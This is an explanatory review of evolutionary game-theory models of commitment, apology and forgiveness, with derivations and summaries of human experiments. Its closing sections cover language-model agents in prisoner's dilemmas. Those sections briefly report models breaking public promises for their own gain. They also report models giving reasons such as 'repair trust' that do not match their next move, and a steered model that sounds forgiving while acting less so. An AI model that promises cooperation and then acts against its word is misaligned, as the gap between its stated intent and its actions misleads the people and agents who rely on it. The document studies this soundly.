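# Apology, forgiveness and commitment in evolutionary game theory, applied to AI agents and AI races

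## Agreements to cooperate, and what mistakes do to them

Evolutionary game theory is the study of which strategies spread in a population when people are more likely to imitate its more successful members. Much of the field concerns why anyone would keep making sacrifices to help a partner who would do better by taking the help and giving nothing back. One possible answer is that partners make agreements. A group of researchers around The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos, Tom Lenaerts and Luis Martinez-Vaquero has modelled when such agreements benefit those who make them, and has since applied this work to artificial agents and to safety commitments between competing AI developers.

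Honest mistakes are the main difficulty. Suppose two players have agreed to cooperate for as long as they deal with each other, and one of them defects by accident. The victim sees the defection but not the intention behind it, and must decide whether to collect compensation and leave, stay and defect in return, or overlook it. The offender must decide whether to carry on as before or prepare for retaliation. The right choice depends on how common mistakes are and how much a deliberate cheater could exploit a partner who overlooks defections.

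### The repeated game

The group's basic model is the donation game, in which two players simultaneously decide each round whether to cooperate. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* defines cooperating as giving up c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b, while a defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because defecting earns a player one point more in that round whatever the partner does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

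Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, since a partner can respond to a defection in a later round, but only if nobody knows which round is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains why, using backward induction. Rational players defect in a known last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then defect in the round before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first. The models avoid this by letting another round follow each round with probability ω, so the average game lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds, or ten when ω = 0.9. The models represent mistakes as noise, α, the probability that a player makes the opposite of the intended move.

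The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Here is what a single slip does to two tit-for-tat players:

| Round | First player | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 1, 1 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 2, −1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | −1, 2 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 2, −1 |
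| 5 | cooperates | defects | −1, 2 |

The alternation continues until another mistake interrupts it, and that mistake may just as easily lead to mutual defection as back to cooperation. While they alternate, each player averages half a point per round instead of one. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, describe a second weakness of tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators can spread through a tit-for-tat population by chance, because nothing selects against them there, and defectors can then exploit them.

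Generous tit-for-tat repairs the first fault by cooperating with a fixed probability after a defection. However, it forgives at random, regardless of what the offender meant or has done since, and it remains open to the same drift. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned a good payoff and changes it otherwise. After a slip, the accidental defector has earned 2 and defects again, while the victim has lost 1 and switches to defection. Both then earn nothing and switch, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. Against a player who always defects, however, the rule does badly because it cooperates every second round and loses 1 each time. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, the strategy is evolutionarily stable only when the benefit is large enough relative to the cost and errors are rare.

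In *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016), tit-for-tat loses its advantage over defectors when players slip in about one move in a hundred (α = 0.01). In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), populations in some games lose efficiency once the minimum noise reaches roughly the same level. Results of this kind also depend on how players adapt. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), learners settled on generous tit-for-tat when they learned at different speeds and on unconditional defection when they all learned at the same speed.

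### How a strategy succeeds in these models

The models usually have a population of 100 players, each with a strategy. From time to time, one player compares payoffs with another and may copy the other's strategy, without reasoning about the game. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other player's lead in payoff and β is the strength of selection. At the group's usual β of 0.1, a player copies an equally successful one half the time, and one who is ten points ahead about 73% of the time. Chance therefore plays a large part, and a worse strategy can sometimes spread.

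Imitation alone eventually leaves everybody playing the same strategy, so the researchers add mutants, players who switch to another strategy at random. They assume that mutants are rare enough for each one's strategy to take over or die out before the next mutant appears. For every pair of strategies, they compute the chance that a mutant playing one will take over a population playing the other. A mutant with neither advantage nor disadvantage succeeds one time in 100. These chances determine the share of time the population spends in each strategy. A frequency of 0.38 in these papers therefore means that the population spends 38% of the time with everybody playing that strategy, not that 38 players in 100 play it at any moment.

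For two strategies there is a shortcut. Strategy A is risk-dominant against B, meaning more likely to take over a population of B than B is to take over a population of A, when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B),

where π(X,Y) is what a player of X earns against a player of Y. The test is exact only for large populations. In effect it asks which strategy earns more when half the population plays each.

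### What counts as a commitment

A commitment here is an agreement, made before play, to cooperate in every round. Arranging it costs ε. Proposers offer agreements and pay this cost, which two proposers split equally. Accepters agree when asked but never propose, and refusers turn down every offer. A player who defects owes the other a compensation δ, and in the basic model the agreement then ends.

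Other modellers have used "commitment" to mean loyalty, the tendency to stay with long-standing partners. Han, Pereira and colleagues distinguish the two in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*. Loyalty grows out of past interactions and requires a choice of partners, whereas their commitments resemble contracts, with terms that both sides know in advance.

The difference between commitment and punishment matters more for the results. In most evolutionary models of costly punishment, a player gives up some of its own payoff to reduce that of a defector who never agreed to anything, and the victim receives nothing. The punisher decides alone, so cooperators can be punished too. Under a commitment, only players who accepted the agreement can be penalized, and the compensation goes to the injured party.

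Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, worked out when commitments pay in a game of a single round without noise. Their proposers refuse to play with anyone who rejects the offer. Two conditions make proposers risk-dominant against all the defecting types in the model:

ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4.

The first bound comes from free-riders, who cooperate only under an agreement that someone else has paid for. Two proposers earn b − c − ε/2 each on average. When a proposer meets a free-rider, the proposer earns b − c − ε and the free-rider earns b − c. Two free-riders earn nothing because neither proposes an agreement. Substituting these payoffs into the inequality above gives the limit on ε. The second bound comes from cheaters, who accept an agreement and then defect. When a proposer meets a cheater, the proposer earns δ − c − ε and the cheater earns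 b − δ. Two cheaters earn nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, arranging the agreement must cost less than about 0.67, and at ε = 0.25 the compensation must exceed about 1.19.

Proposing agreements is worthwhile when the cost of arranging them, ε, is low and the penalty for breaking them, δ, is high. Once δ is above its threshold, raising it further barely helps proposers, whereas every rise in ε helps free-riders. Han and colleagues found that proposers can tolerate an arrangement cost three times as high if they insist that partners share it. At a cost of about 0.05, punishment without an agreement needed a much larger penalty, around 14, to reach the same level of cooperation. It did better than commitment when costs were high, because free-riders can be punished too.

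These results assume that compensation can be enforced. If the victim collects δ only with probability p, then pδ has to meet the threshold. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) model players who can accept a non-binding agreement and later leave the game for a safe payoff. The option to leave made players slightly more willing to accept, but cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as accepting had any cost. A reward of more than about 0.75 for players who kept the agreement restored widespread cooperation. Reputation can also support agreements. In *Words are not Wind* (2023), public joint commitments combined with reputation sustained cooperation in a single-round game in almost all cases where the benefit exceeded the combined costs of cooperating and of making the arrangement.

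### Revenge after a breach

Most agreements cover more than one encounter. This spreads the arrangement cost (ε = 0.25 over ten rounds is 0.025 a round), but a mistake in round two can spoil the remaining eight. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) extends the commitment model to the repeated game with noise. Its first version has no apology or forgiveness. Each strategy in this version specifies whether the player proposes, accepts or refuses an agreement, whether they cooperate or defect under one, and how they play without one (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or its reverse).

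The researchers ran the model under four rules, which differ in whether play continues after a partner refuses an agreement and after somebody breaks one. They did this because it was not obvious what players should do when there is no agreement left to keep. The table gives the share of time the population spent with proposers who keep their agreements, summed from the shares in the paper's supplement. The settings were ω = 0.9, b/c = 2, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4.

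| Rule | After a refusal | After a breach | Share at α = 0.001 | Share at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | play on | play on | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| NP | stop | play on | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| PN | play on | stop | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| NN | stop | stop | 0.36 | 0.11 |

When mistakes are rare, the rules differ moderately. When one move in ten goes wrong, proposers who stop playing after a breach become far less common, while those who play on remain nearly as common. The successful ones play on by defecting. Under PP at this error rate, the population spent 38% of its time with proposers who cooperate until the agreement breaks and then defect in every remaining round, which the researchers call revenge. It spent only 11% with proposers who switch to tit-for-tat. Revenge also did best when each player could choose among the four rules, except in a few cases where tit-for-tat did.

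A cheater's payoffs explain much of this. Without noise, a cheater who accepts an agreement and defects at once gains 2 points and pays 4 in compensation. If the proposer kept cooperating, the cheater would gain 2 points in each of the nine further rounds expected, recovering the loss after the first. If the proposer defects for good, the cheater gains nothing more and stays two points down. Revenge therefore prevents cheaters from profiting by paying the compensation and continuing to exploit the proposer.

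Leaving the game would cut the cheater off just as well. Staying and defecting is presumably better because a defector earns 2 whenever the partner cooperates, whether by strategy or by mistake, while a player who has left earns nothing.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found more cooperation in a population of such players than in the same game without commitments, even though the players are unforgiving. Cooperation was highest under PP, at about 0.6 against 0.4 for defection. NN shows less defection, but only because many rounds go unplayed, which benefits nobody. The 0.6 is their single rounded figure, although cooperation falls as noise rises.

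In the model, two honest proposers both avoid a slip in any one round with probability (1 − α)², so their agreement lasts 1/(1 − ω(1 − α)²) rounds on average, counting the round in which it breaks. At α = 0.01 that is about 8.5 rounds out of ten. At α = 0.1 it is 3.7, and the pair spends the other 6.3 rounds defecting against each other. Each then earns about 4 points over the whole game, before the cost of the agreement, compared with 9 if they had overlooked every slip. About four in ten of their moves are still cooperative. In a population of refusers who always defect, only one move in ten is cooperative, always by mistake. Revenge can therefore raise cooperation across the population by keeping such defectors from taking over, even though an honest pair loses more than half of what it could have earned.

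These results could be a product of the rare-mutant assumption, which never lets strategies coexist for long. Song and Han defend the assumption by arguing that its predictions have held well beyond very small mutation rates. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2017) tested it by allowing mixed populations. In single-round games, the assumption had hidden a stable mixture of proposers and accepters. Where proposers had to pay before knowing the partner's answer, removing the accepters let defectors take over. In repeated games no such mixtures appeared and accepters mostly hindered proposers, so the assumption seems fairly harmless for the revenge result.

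Raising the compensation δ deters cheaters, but it doesn't restore the rounds of cooperation lost when a mistake ends an agreement. Between two honest players, the compensation goes back and forth and cancels out over time. To avoid losing those rounds, the agreement has to continue after a mistake, and the group proposes that the offender make an apology payment to keep it going.

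## How costly an apology must be before forgiveness pays

A player who has defected by mistake can try to restore cooperation by cooperating for the next few rounds and tolerating any retaliation. Han and colleagues regard this as an implicit apology, and an inefficient one, since it may not settle the conflict. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* instead models an explicit apology, in which the offender pays an amount γ to the injured partner before the next round, and the partner forgives by continuing the agreement. The model doesn't include words or remorse, so a "sincere" apology is one with a large enough γ.

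Such a payment attracts fake committers, who accept the agreement, defect on purpose in every round and apologise each time so that their partners keep cooperating. Honest players also defect occasionally by mistake and apologise, and partners forgive both kinds of player alike. The payment therefore has to be large enough to make constant defection unprofitable but small enough that honest players can afford their occasional mistakes.

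### The sincerity threshold

The threshold is easiest to derive without noise or arrangement costs. In each round with an honest partner, a fake committer receives b and pays γ, earning b − γ. The honest partner pays c to cooperate and receives γ, earning γ − c. Two honest players earn b − c each. Two fake committers earn nothing, because any apologies between them cancel out. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs per round are:

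| Apology γ | Honest, with honest | Honest, with fake | Fake, with honest | Fake, with fake | Honest total | Fake total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The risk-dominance test compares the two totals. Honest play is risk-dominant when (b − c) + (γ − c) > b − γ, which simplifies to γ > c.

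The threshold is c rather than b because an honest partner cooperates either way, so a fake committer receives b whether or not it defects. Defecting saves it only the cost c, so if the apology costs more than c, cheating earns less than keeping the agreement. At γ = 1.5, a fake committer still gains half a point from every defection, but it would have gained more by cooperating. Against a fake committer, an honest player earns γ − c and another fake committer earns nothing. Honesty therefore earns more than cheating against either type exactly when γ > c, so in this simple case it doesn't matter how common each type is.

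An honest player loses b when a partner defects, so an apology must be worth at least b to compensate the victim in full. An apology worth between c and b deters cheats but covers only part of the victim's loss.

Arrangement costs raise the threshold when cheats leave others to pay them. In their 2015 paper, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that γ must exceed c against fake committers who propose agreements themselves, and c + 3ε/4 against those who only accept them. (The paper prints the proposing cheat's payoff with +γ where −γ belongs. This is evidently a misprint, since with a plus sign no apology could ever be large enough.)

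### Apology with and without a commitment

Han and colleagues' main strategy, COMA, proposes a commitment before the first round, cooperates, and apologises whenever it defects by mistake. A partner who defects without apologising ends the agreement and owes the compensation δ. The researchers set COMA against unconditional cooperators and three kinds of defector, with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.05, ω = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 2.5 and γ = 2. COMA is risk-dominant against each defector under a different condition:

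| Opponent | Behaviour | Condition for COMA | At these settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure defector | refuses the agreement and defects | arranging it must be cheap relative to the gains from cooperation | ε below 18 |
| Fake committer | accepts, defects and always apologises | the apology must cover the cost of cooperating and part of the arrangement cost | γ above about 1.08 |
| Fake apologiser | accepts, defects and never apologises, but takes apologies from others | the compensation must be large | δ above about 2.15 |

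The limit on the arrangement cost ε is 2(b − c)(1 − 2α)/(1 − ω). It is loose because players pay ε once and then cooperate for ten rounds on average. The limit on γ is c + 3ε(1 − ω)/(4(1 − 2α)), which is the earlier threshold with the arrangement cost spread over the game. The limit on δ rises with the cooperation cost c and with ε, and very slightly with γ.

With all three conditions met, the population spent 75% of its time with COMA. When the researchers removed the commitment, the remaining strategy, which apologises and forgives but cannot claim compensation, had a share of 23%. The share of fake apologisers rose from 6% against COMA to 48%, because they no longer lost δ when they failed to apologise.

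Without compensation, only the loss of valuable cooperation can deter fake apologisers, so b must be large relative to c. Han and colleagues put the requirement at b > 6c. They note that tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift already sustain cooperation when b is that high relative to c.

Their payoff table implies looser limits, about 0.77 for δ and a little over 3c for b. The published formula appears to count some of the cost of cooperating twice. A more important discrepancy is that the paper describes interactions as ending once a defector fails to apologise, but the payoffs match an honest player who withdraws for one round and then cooperates again, which lets a fake apologiser exploit the partner every second round. If the withdrawal were permanent, the fake apologiser would gain 2 points once, while two honest players would earn about 10 each over an average game. Apology could then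 survive against fake apologisers without any compensation. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when both players defect permanently after a break, but by this arithmetic the gap between 75% and 23% should narrow considerably.

For the strategy without a commitment, the best apology payment γ levelled off as b/c rose, and more costly apologies made the strategy less common. For COMA, the best γ was much higher and kept rising with b/c. The paper sums this up as "commitments bring about sincerity", meaning that players do best with more costly apologies when an agreement is in place. A high γ keeps out fake committers, but it is of little use unless δ discourages partners from refusing to pay it.

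COMA also did better than tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift at noise levels up to 0.2. When the researchers removed COMA from that population, defectors took over.

### Paying too little and paying too much

Players in the 2013 model could not choose revenge, which had been the most successful response to a breach in the game without apology. To make revenge compete with apology and forgiveness, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues added to every strategy a choice of whether to apologise, and every apology was automatically forgiven. They kept the settings of their model without apology, including δ = 4.

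When γ was below c, fake committers took over and cooperation fell below its level under revenge alone. An apology with so low a γ is therefore worse than none, because it keeps honest players in agreements with cheats that revenge would have ended. When γ was above c, honest apologisers became the most successful players under all four rules for what happens after a refusal or a breach, and cooperation rose above the revenge level. They did best when γ was between c and δ.

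The upper end of that range comes from encounters between honest players who apologise and honest players who don't. When an apologiser makes a mistake, the partner receives γ, and when the partner makes one, the apologiser receives δ. If γ is greater than δ, the apologiser gives more per mistake than it receives. Apologisers can still do better than revenge players when γ is somewhat above δ because, with one move in ten going wrong, a pair of apologisers earns more than twice as much as a pair of revenge players. By the risk-dominance test, apologisers keep their advantage over revenge players up to about γ = 8.8. In the simulations, which included all the other strategies, revenge returned to the lead at about γ = 7 when players continued after refusals and breaches, and at higher values under the other rules.

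Free forgiveness (γ = 0) helped only when b was at least about three times c. Below that ratio, the more readily players forgave, the worse they did. The general pattern held for selection strengths from 0.001 to 1 and when players sometimes erred in apologising or forgiving. It also held in the 2017 study by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues that allowed mixed populations, though the cheats who took over at low γ in that study were accepters rather than proposers.

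In all of these versions, the researchers fixed the size of the apology payment. In another version, each player had its own payment and its own minimum for forgiving others. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly, presumably because they could not forgive copies of themselves. For example, a player who offers 2 and demands 3 ends the agreement the first time a partner with the same strategy makes a mistake. The surviving payments were in the same range as before. Noise narrowed that range, and apology mattered less when b/c was very low.

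Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues found something similar in repeated public goods games, in which several players contribute to a common pool and can pay to expel defectors. In *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, they report that cooperators generally preferred not to exclude defectors for long, and that cooperation lasted only if a defector paid to repair the damage straight away.

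### What the threshold takes for granted

The condition γ > c assumes that both players see every defection. If partners notice only half of them, a fake committer pays γ only half the time and the threshold doubles to 2c. Visible moves also prevent players from falsely claiming to have been harmed, which matters because the most successful range of γ extends past b. At γ = 3, a victim earns 2 from a round in which the partner defects and only 1 from a round of mutual cooperation. Outside the model, a victim would then have a reason to exaggerate a harm or provoke one.

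Enforcement is also free, and victims collect δ without delay or dispute. A victim who had to spend 1 point to recover δ = 2.5 would be left with 1.5, and might choose not to pursue it.

Finally, the threshold for an apology depends on the offender's cost of cooperating, c, which these models assume is known and the same for every player. If cooperating cost one player 3 instead of 1, that player would lose less by defecting and making an apology that costs 2 than by cooperating, although 2 is well above the threshold for everybody else. A single fixed apology cost can separate mistakes from cheating only if players' costs of cooperating are similar.

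### Guilt that is hard to fake

An apology might also be credible because it is hard for cheats to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, modelled this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without prior agreements or compensation. Their guilt-prone players cooperate, apologise for accidental defections and forgive anyone whose apology convinces them. If a partner defects without a convincing apology, they defect against that partner from then on. Fakers always defect and then apologise, but their apologies convince the partner only with a certain probability. Apologising may also carry a cost to the apologiser.

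In 10,000 simulations, games lasted 20 rounds on average and players made errors in one move in a hundred. The success of guilt was measured by how many starting populations ended up entirely guilt-prone. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, guilt evolved most often with an apology cost of 0.4. When they succeeded 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When faking was harder still, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened honest players without doing much to expose fakers.

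In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator gains one point over cooperating. If fakers always succeeded, an apology would have to cost roughly that much to deter them, by the same logic as γ > c. The best costs are well below one because a faker must convince the partner after every defection. At a 95% success rate, the first failure comes after 20 apologies on average, and at 90% after ten. Once an apology fails, the guilt-prone partner never cooperates again. Honest players apologise rarely, and their apologies always succeed.

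Cost and detection can thus substitute for each other, and *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) gives the general rule that apology works only if it is costly, hard to fake, or both. Rosenstock and O'Connor's results also suggest that an agreement is not strictly necessary. In their model, the threat of permanent defection serves the same purpose as δ does for COMA. But they find that universal defection is always stable, so a population that starts with too few guilt-prone players stays uncooperative. They also assume that honest players always convince others, which is generous because they themselves note that guilt has no distinctive facial expression or posture.

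### Experiments with people

*Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) starts from a signalling model in which the victim doesn't know whether the offender values the relationship. An apology can show that the offender does if it costs more than the gain from one act of exploitation and less than the value of future cooperation. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the lower limit would be b, not c, because the model's exploiter has no interest in the relationship and weighs the cost of apologising against the gain already made, whereas a fake committer's alternative is to cooperate.

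They then tested whether victims respond to cost:

- Sixty students imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed electronic dictionary late. They rated the apology as more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch.
- Seventy-seven students read about friends who went to some trouble to apologise quickly, for example by rebooking a flight. The victims in these stories gained nothing from the expense, yet the students again rated the costly apologies as more sincere.
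- Forty-two students believed that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and then apologised, either for free or by paying a 500-yen fee to the experimenter. Seven of the 21 who received a free apology sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received a costly one.

In each experiment, making an apology costly raised its perceived sincerity by roughly one standard deviation. The second and third show that an apology can gain credibility from money or effort that never reaches the victim. This kind of cost is closer to Rosenstock and O'Connor's than to the transfer γ. None of the three experiments tests the sincerity threshold, because the researchers scripted the apologies and no participant had to decide whether cheating and then apologising was worth the cost.

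Ohtsubo and Higuchi, in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, found that costlier apologies increased both perceived sincerity and forgiveness, whether the offence was accidental, ambiguous or malicious. The effect on forgiveness was smaller. Earlier work had found that cost made no difference to forgiveness after accidents, and they expected the same, but they failed to replicate that result.

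Free apologies often work too, which the evolutionary models do not predict at low b/c. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which betrayed participants were more likely to resume cooperation after an apology. Ohtsubo and Watanabe report that costly apologies worked better than free ones in that experiment. They also report that another study found little benefit from free apologies, while Ho found that free ones helped and that the level of cost did not matter. Ho's theory allows free apologies to work because they can stay honest if false ones bring punishment later. In *Apologies as Signals* (2012), Ho also predicts more apologies in long relationships and between well-matched partners, who have more to lose.

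In the largest test, conducted outside the laboratory, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) studied 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. Their paper, *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, reports that some forms of apology could backfire and that money was more effective than words. This fits the models' emphasis on payment, although a company and its customer do not have equal power to harm each other, as the players in the models do.

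McCullough and colleagues studied why apologies work by following 337 people whom a friend, partner or other associate had recently harmed (*Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans*). After apologies and offers of compensation, victims tended to value the relationship more and to see less risk of further exploitation, and both changes were associated with faster forgiveness. Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021) supported the role of relationship value by experimentally varying both the apology and the value of the relationship (*Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*). In the evolutionary models, an apology cannot change how a player values the relationship or judges the risk of exploitation, because the benefits of cooperation and the expected length of the game are fixed from the start, and a player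 forgives as soon as the payment is high enough.

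## Artificial agents that apologise and compensate

Software agents that make agreements for people can break those agreements by accident, and their partners then need a way to respond. In 2016, Lenaerts and colleagues proposed that designers build commitment, apology and forgiveness into such agents. They had in mind devices that exchange information for their users while the users do other things.

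The argument for agents that can apologise starts from the result that revenge is the most successful response to a broken agreement when players cannot apologise. This suggests that simple agents bound by agreements should also be strict with offenders and shut them out of the shared activity. Users would then have to keep settling disputes between their agents, which defeats the purpose of delegating. A conflict between two agents could also damage the relationship between their users. Agents that could apologise and forgive would settle most of these disputes themselves.

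In the models, revenge spreads because players copy whoever earns more, but a designer can write an agent that overlooks a first offence. So the evolutionary result applies to designed agents only if users keep switching to the ones that perform best, and agents that forgive too easily fall out of use. That seems plausible, but Lenaerts and colleagues don't model it. They also point out that forgiveness between people depends on the severity of the offence, the offender's intention and past behaviour, and any apology. Their models cover the apology and, in part, how often the offender has defected before.

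### What a penalty costs a program

In the models, the apology payment γ and the compensation δ are in the same units as every other payoff. It is less clear what a program would lose in either case. Lenaerts and colleagues suggest that any measurable penalty would do if it hinders what the agent is designed to achieve, and their main candidate is reputation. An agent that broke an agreement would lose standing with other agents or with its own user, and this loss could serve as the compensation. Agents could also skip the cost of arranging an agreement when a partner is highly reputable, and demand more compensation from partners with poor records.

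A lost reputation, unlike the compensation δ, gives the victim nothing, so the penalty has to be larger. In the single-round commitment model, a proposer who meets a cheater would earn −c − ε instead of δ − c − ε. To pass the risk-dominance test, the penalty δ would have to exceed 2c + 3ε/2, exactly twice the original threshold. With c = 1 and ε = 0.25, the offender's reputational loss would have to be about 2.4 points instead of 1.2.

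The proposal also leaves open who would enforce a penalty. Someone would have to record the scores, decide whether a breach occurred and stop agents with bad records from returning under new names. An agent's user and its trading partners might rate the same action differently. Lenaerts and colleagues recognise this conflict but don't resolve it.

In experiments with language models so far, enforced payments have supported cooperation better than reputation has. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where self-interest works against cooperation, with each model told to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the models achieved 7% of the gain available from full cooperation. When they changed partners every round and could see their partners' records, they achieved 32%, or 23% if the records also covered the partners'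 earlier partners. When they could vote on a contract that transferred points between players according to their moves, they achieved 80%.

The game software made those transfers automatically, so the 80% result applies only where enforcement is already in place. The comparison also puts reputation at a disadvantage, because changing partners makes cooperation harder. Models that played repeatedly with the same partner achieved 59%. Reputation in this experiment was information about strangers, not a penalty for breaking an agreement.

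### Free apologies between language models

Language models often do not forgive a defection when there is no apology. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told each model how the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma had ended and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. When the model had cooperated and its partner had defected, four of the five models never cooperated in the next round, while Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times. The models differed more when they had defected and their partner had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated next, GPT-5 did so 27 times and GPT-4o never did.

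Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, including Han, adapted this method to study apologies in *From Apology to Action* (2026). They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3, pairing each model with a copy of itself. The researchers set the outcome of the previous round themselves. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's decisions, messages and reasons, both agents made one more move and the trial ended.

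The agents received penalties instead of rewards, so lower numbers were better. An agent that defected alone received no penalty, and its partner received a penalty of 10. When both agents cooperated, each received a penalty of 2 in the "conventional" and "mild" games and 5 in the "harsh" one. When both defected, each received a penalty of 6 in the conventional game and 8 in the other two.

The researchers repeated every combination of conditions ten times, producing 8,640 game records. In 7,680 of them, the agents received a made-up history of an earlier round, including who had apologised. Another 480 had no history, and in the last 480 the agents could add compensation to an apology.

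GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, whether or not their partner had also defected, and rarely apologised otherwise. Claude was less consistent. Without a history, it apologised in 17 of 30 trials after exploiting its partner and in 6 of 30 after its partner had exploited it. It also sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the harsh game. With a history, Claude apologised after exploiting its partner about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had.

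In trials without a history, Mistral apologised whenever only one agent had defected, even when Mistral was the victim. In trials with a history, it apologised slightly more often as the victim than as the offender.

The next table shows how often each agent cooperated after a free apology, combining trials with and without a history. "Partner" means the agent that received the apology, although it may have apologised too.

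| Model | Apologiser cooperated after exploiting partner | Partner cooperated | Apologiser cooperated after mutual defection | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always followed their apologies with cooperation, but partners they had exploited often defected anyway. Both models apologised after nearly every defection, so there are almost no trials without an apology for comparison.

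Claude's results do allow a comparison. When it exploited its partner and didn't apologise, it cooperated 41% of the time and its partner 46%, well below the rates in the table. But the apology may not be the cause of the difference, because Claude apologised much more often when the history showed that both agents had apologised before, and that history could have made both more cooperative.

Mistral was sometimes less likely to cooperate after apologising. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. When it apologised after its partner had exploited it, it cooperated only about 20% of the time. All 30 of these trials without a history ended in mutual defection, even though both agents had apologised.

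### When the words and the move disagree

The reasons agents gave were also a poor guide to whether cooperation would follow. After exploiting a partner, Claude and Mistral both often chose "repair trust" as their reason, but mutual cooperation followed in about 74% of those trials for Claude and 23% for Mistral. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) similarly found that frontier models readily broke public promises when it served their interests.

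Some of these mismatches may come from misreading the game. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and the agents confused the two in several messages. After one round of mutual cooperation, Claude apologised and wrote, "Let's try cooperating with mutual OptionA next round", which would have raised both penalties. When compensation was available, Claude apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, and mutual defection followed every time. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution against treating such cases as deception. If an agent mistook Option A for cooperation, its apology was consistent with its next move, and the measured cooperation rate understates how often it tried to cooperate.

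A model can also sound more forgiving while acting less forgivingly. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, altered the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, to make it more forgiving. They then let it send up to $100 to a partner, who would receive triple the amount and decide how much to return. In one scenario, the partner had previously returned nothing but had apologised. As the researchers strengthened the intervention, another language model rated Qwen's responses as more forgiving, yet Qwen sent less money. It described small sums of around $30 as a careful way to rebuild trust. The same thing happened in the scenario without an apology, so the result is more about forgiveness in general than about the effect of apologising.

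### Apologies with compensation

In their second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising agent take on some of its partner's penalty. No agent did so after cooperating in a round. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had exploited its partner. All four models apologised in each of these trials, so they differed only in whether they took on any of the penalty.

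| Model | Trials with payment | Average payment | Mutual cooperation after payment | Mutual cooperation without payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no trials |

Gemini provides the best evidence that payment helped. It cooperated after every apology, paid or not, so any difference in outcomes came from its partner's response. The partner cooperated in all eight trials with a payment and defected in 18 of the 22 without one. That gap is too large to be chance, but Gemini chose when to pay, and it may have paid in games or with messages that made its partner more likely to cooperate anyway.

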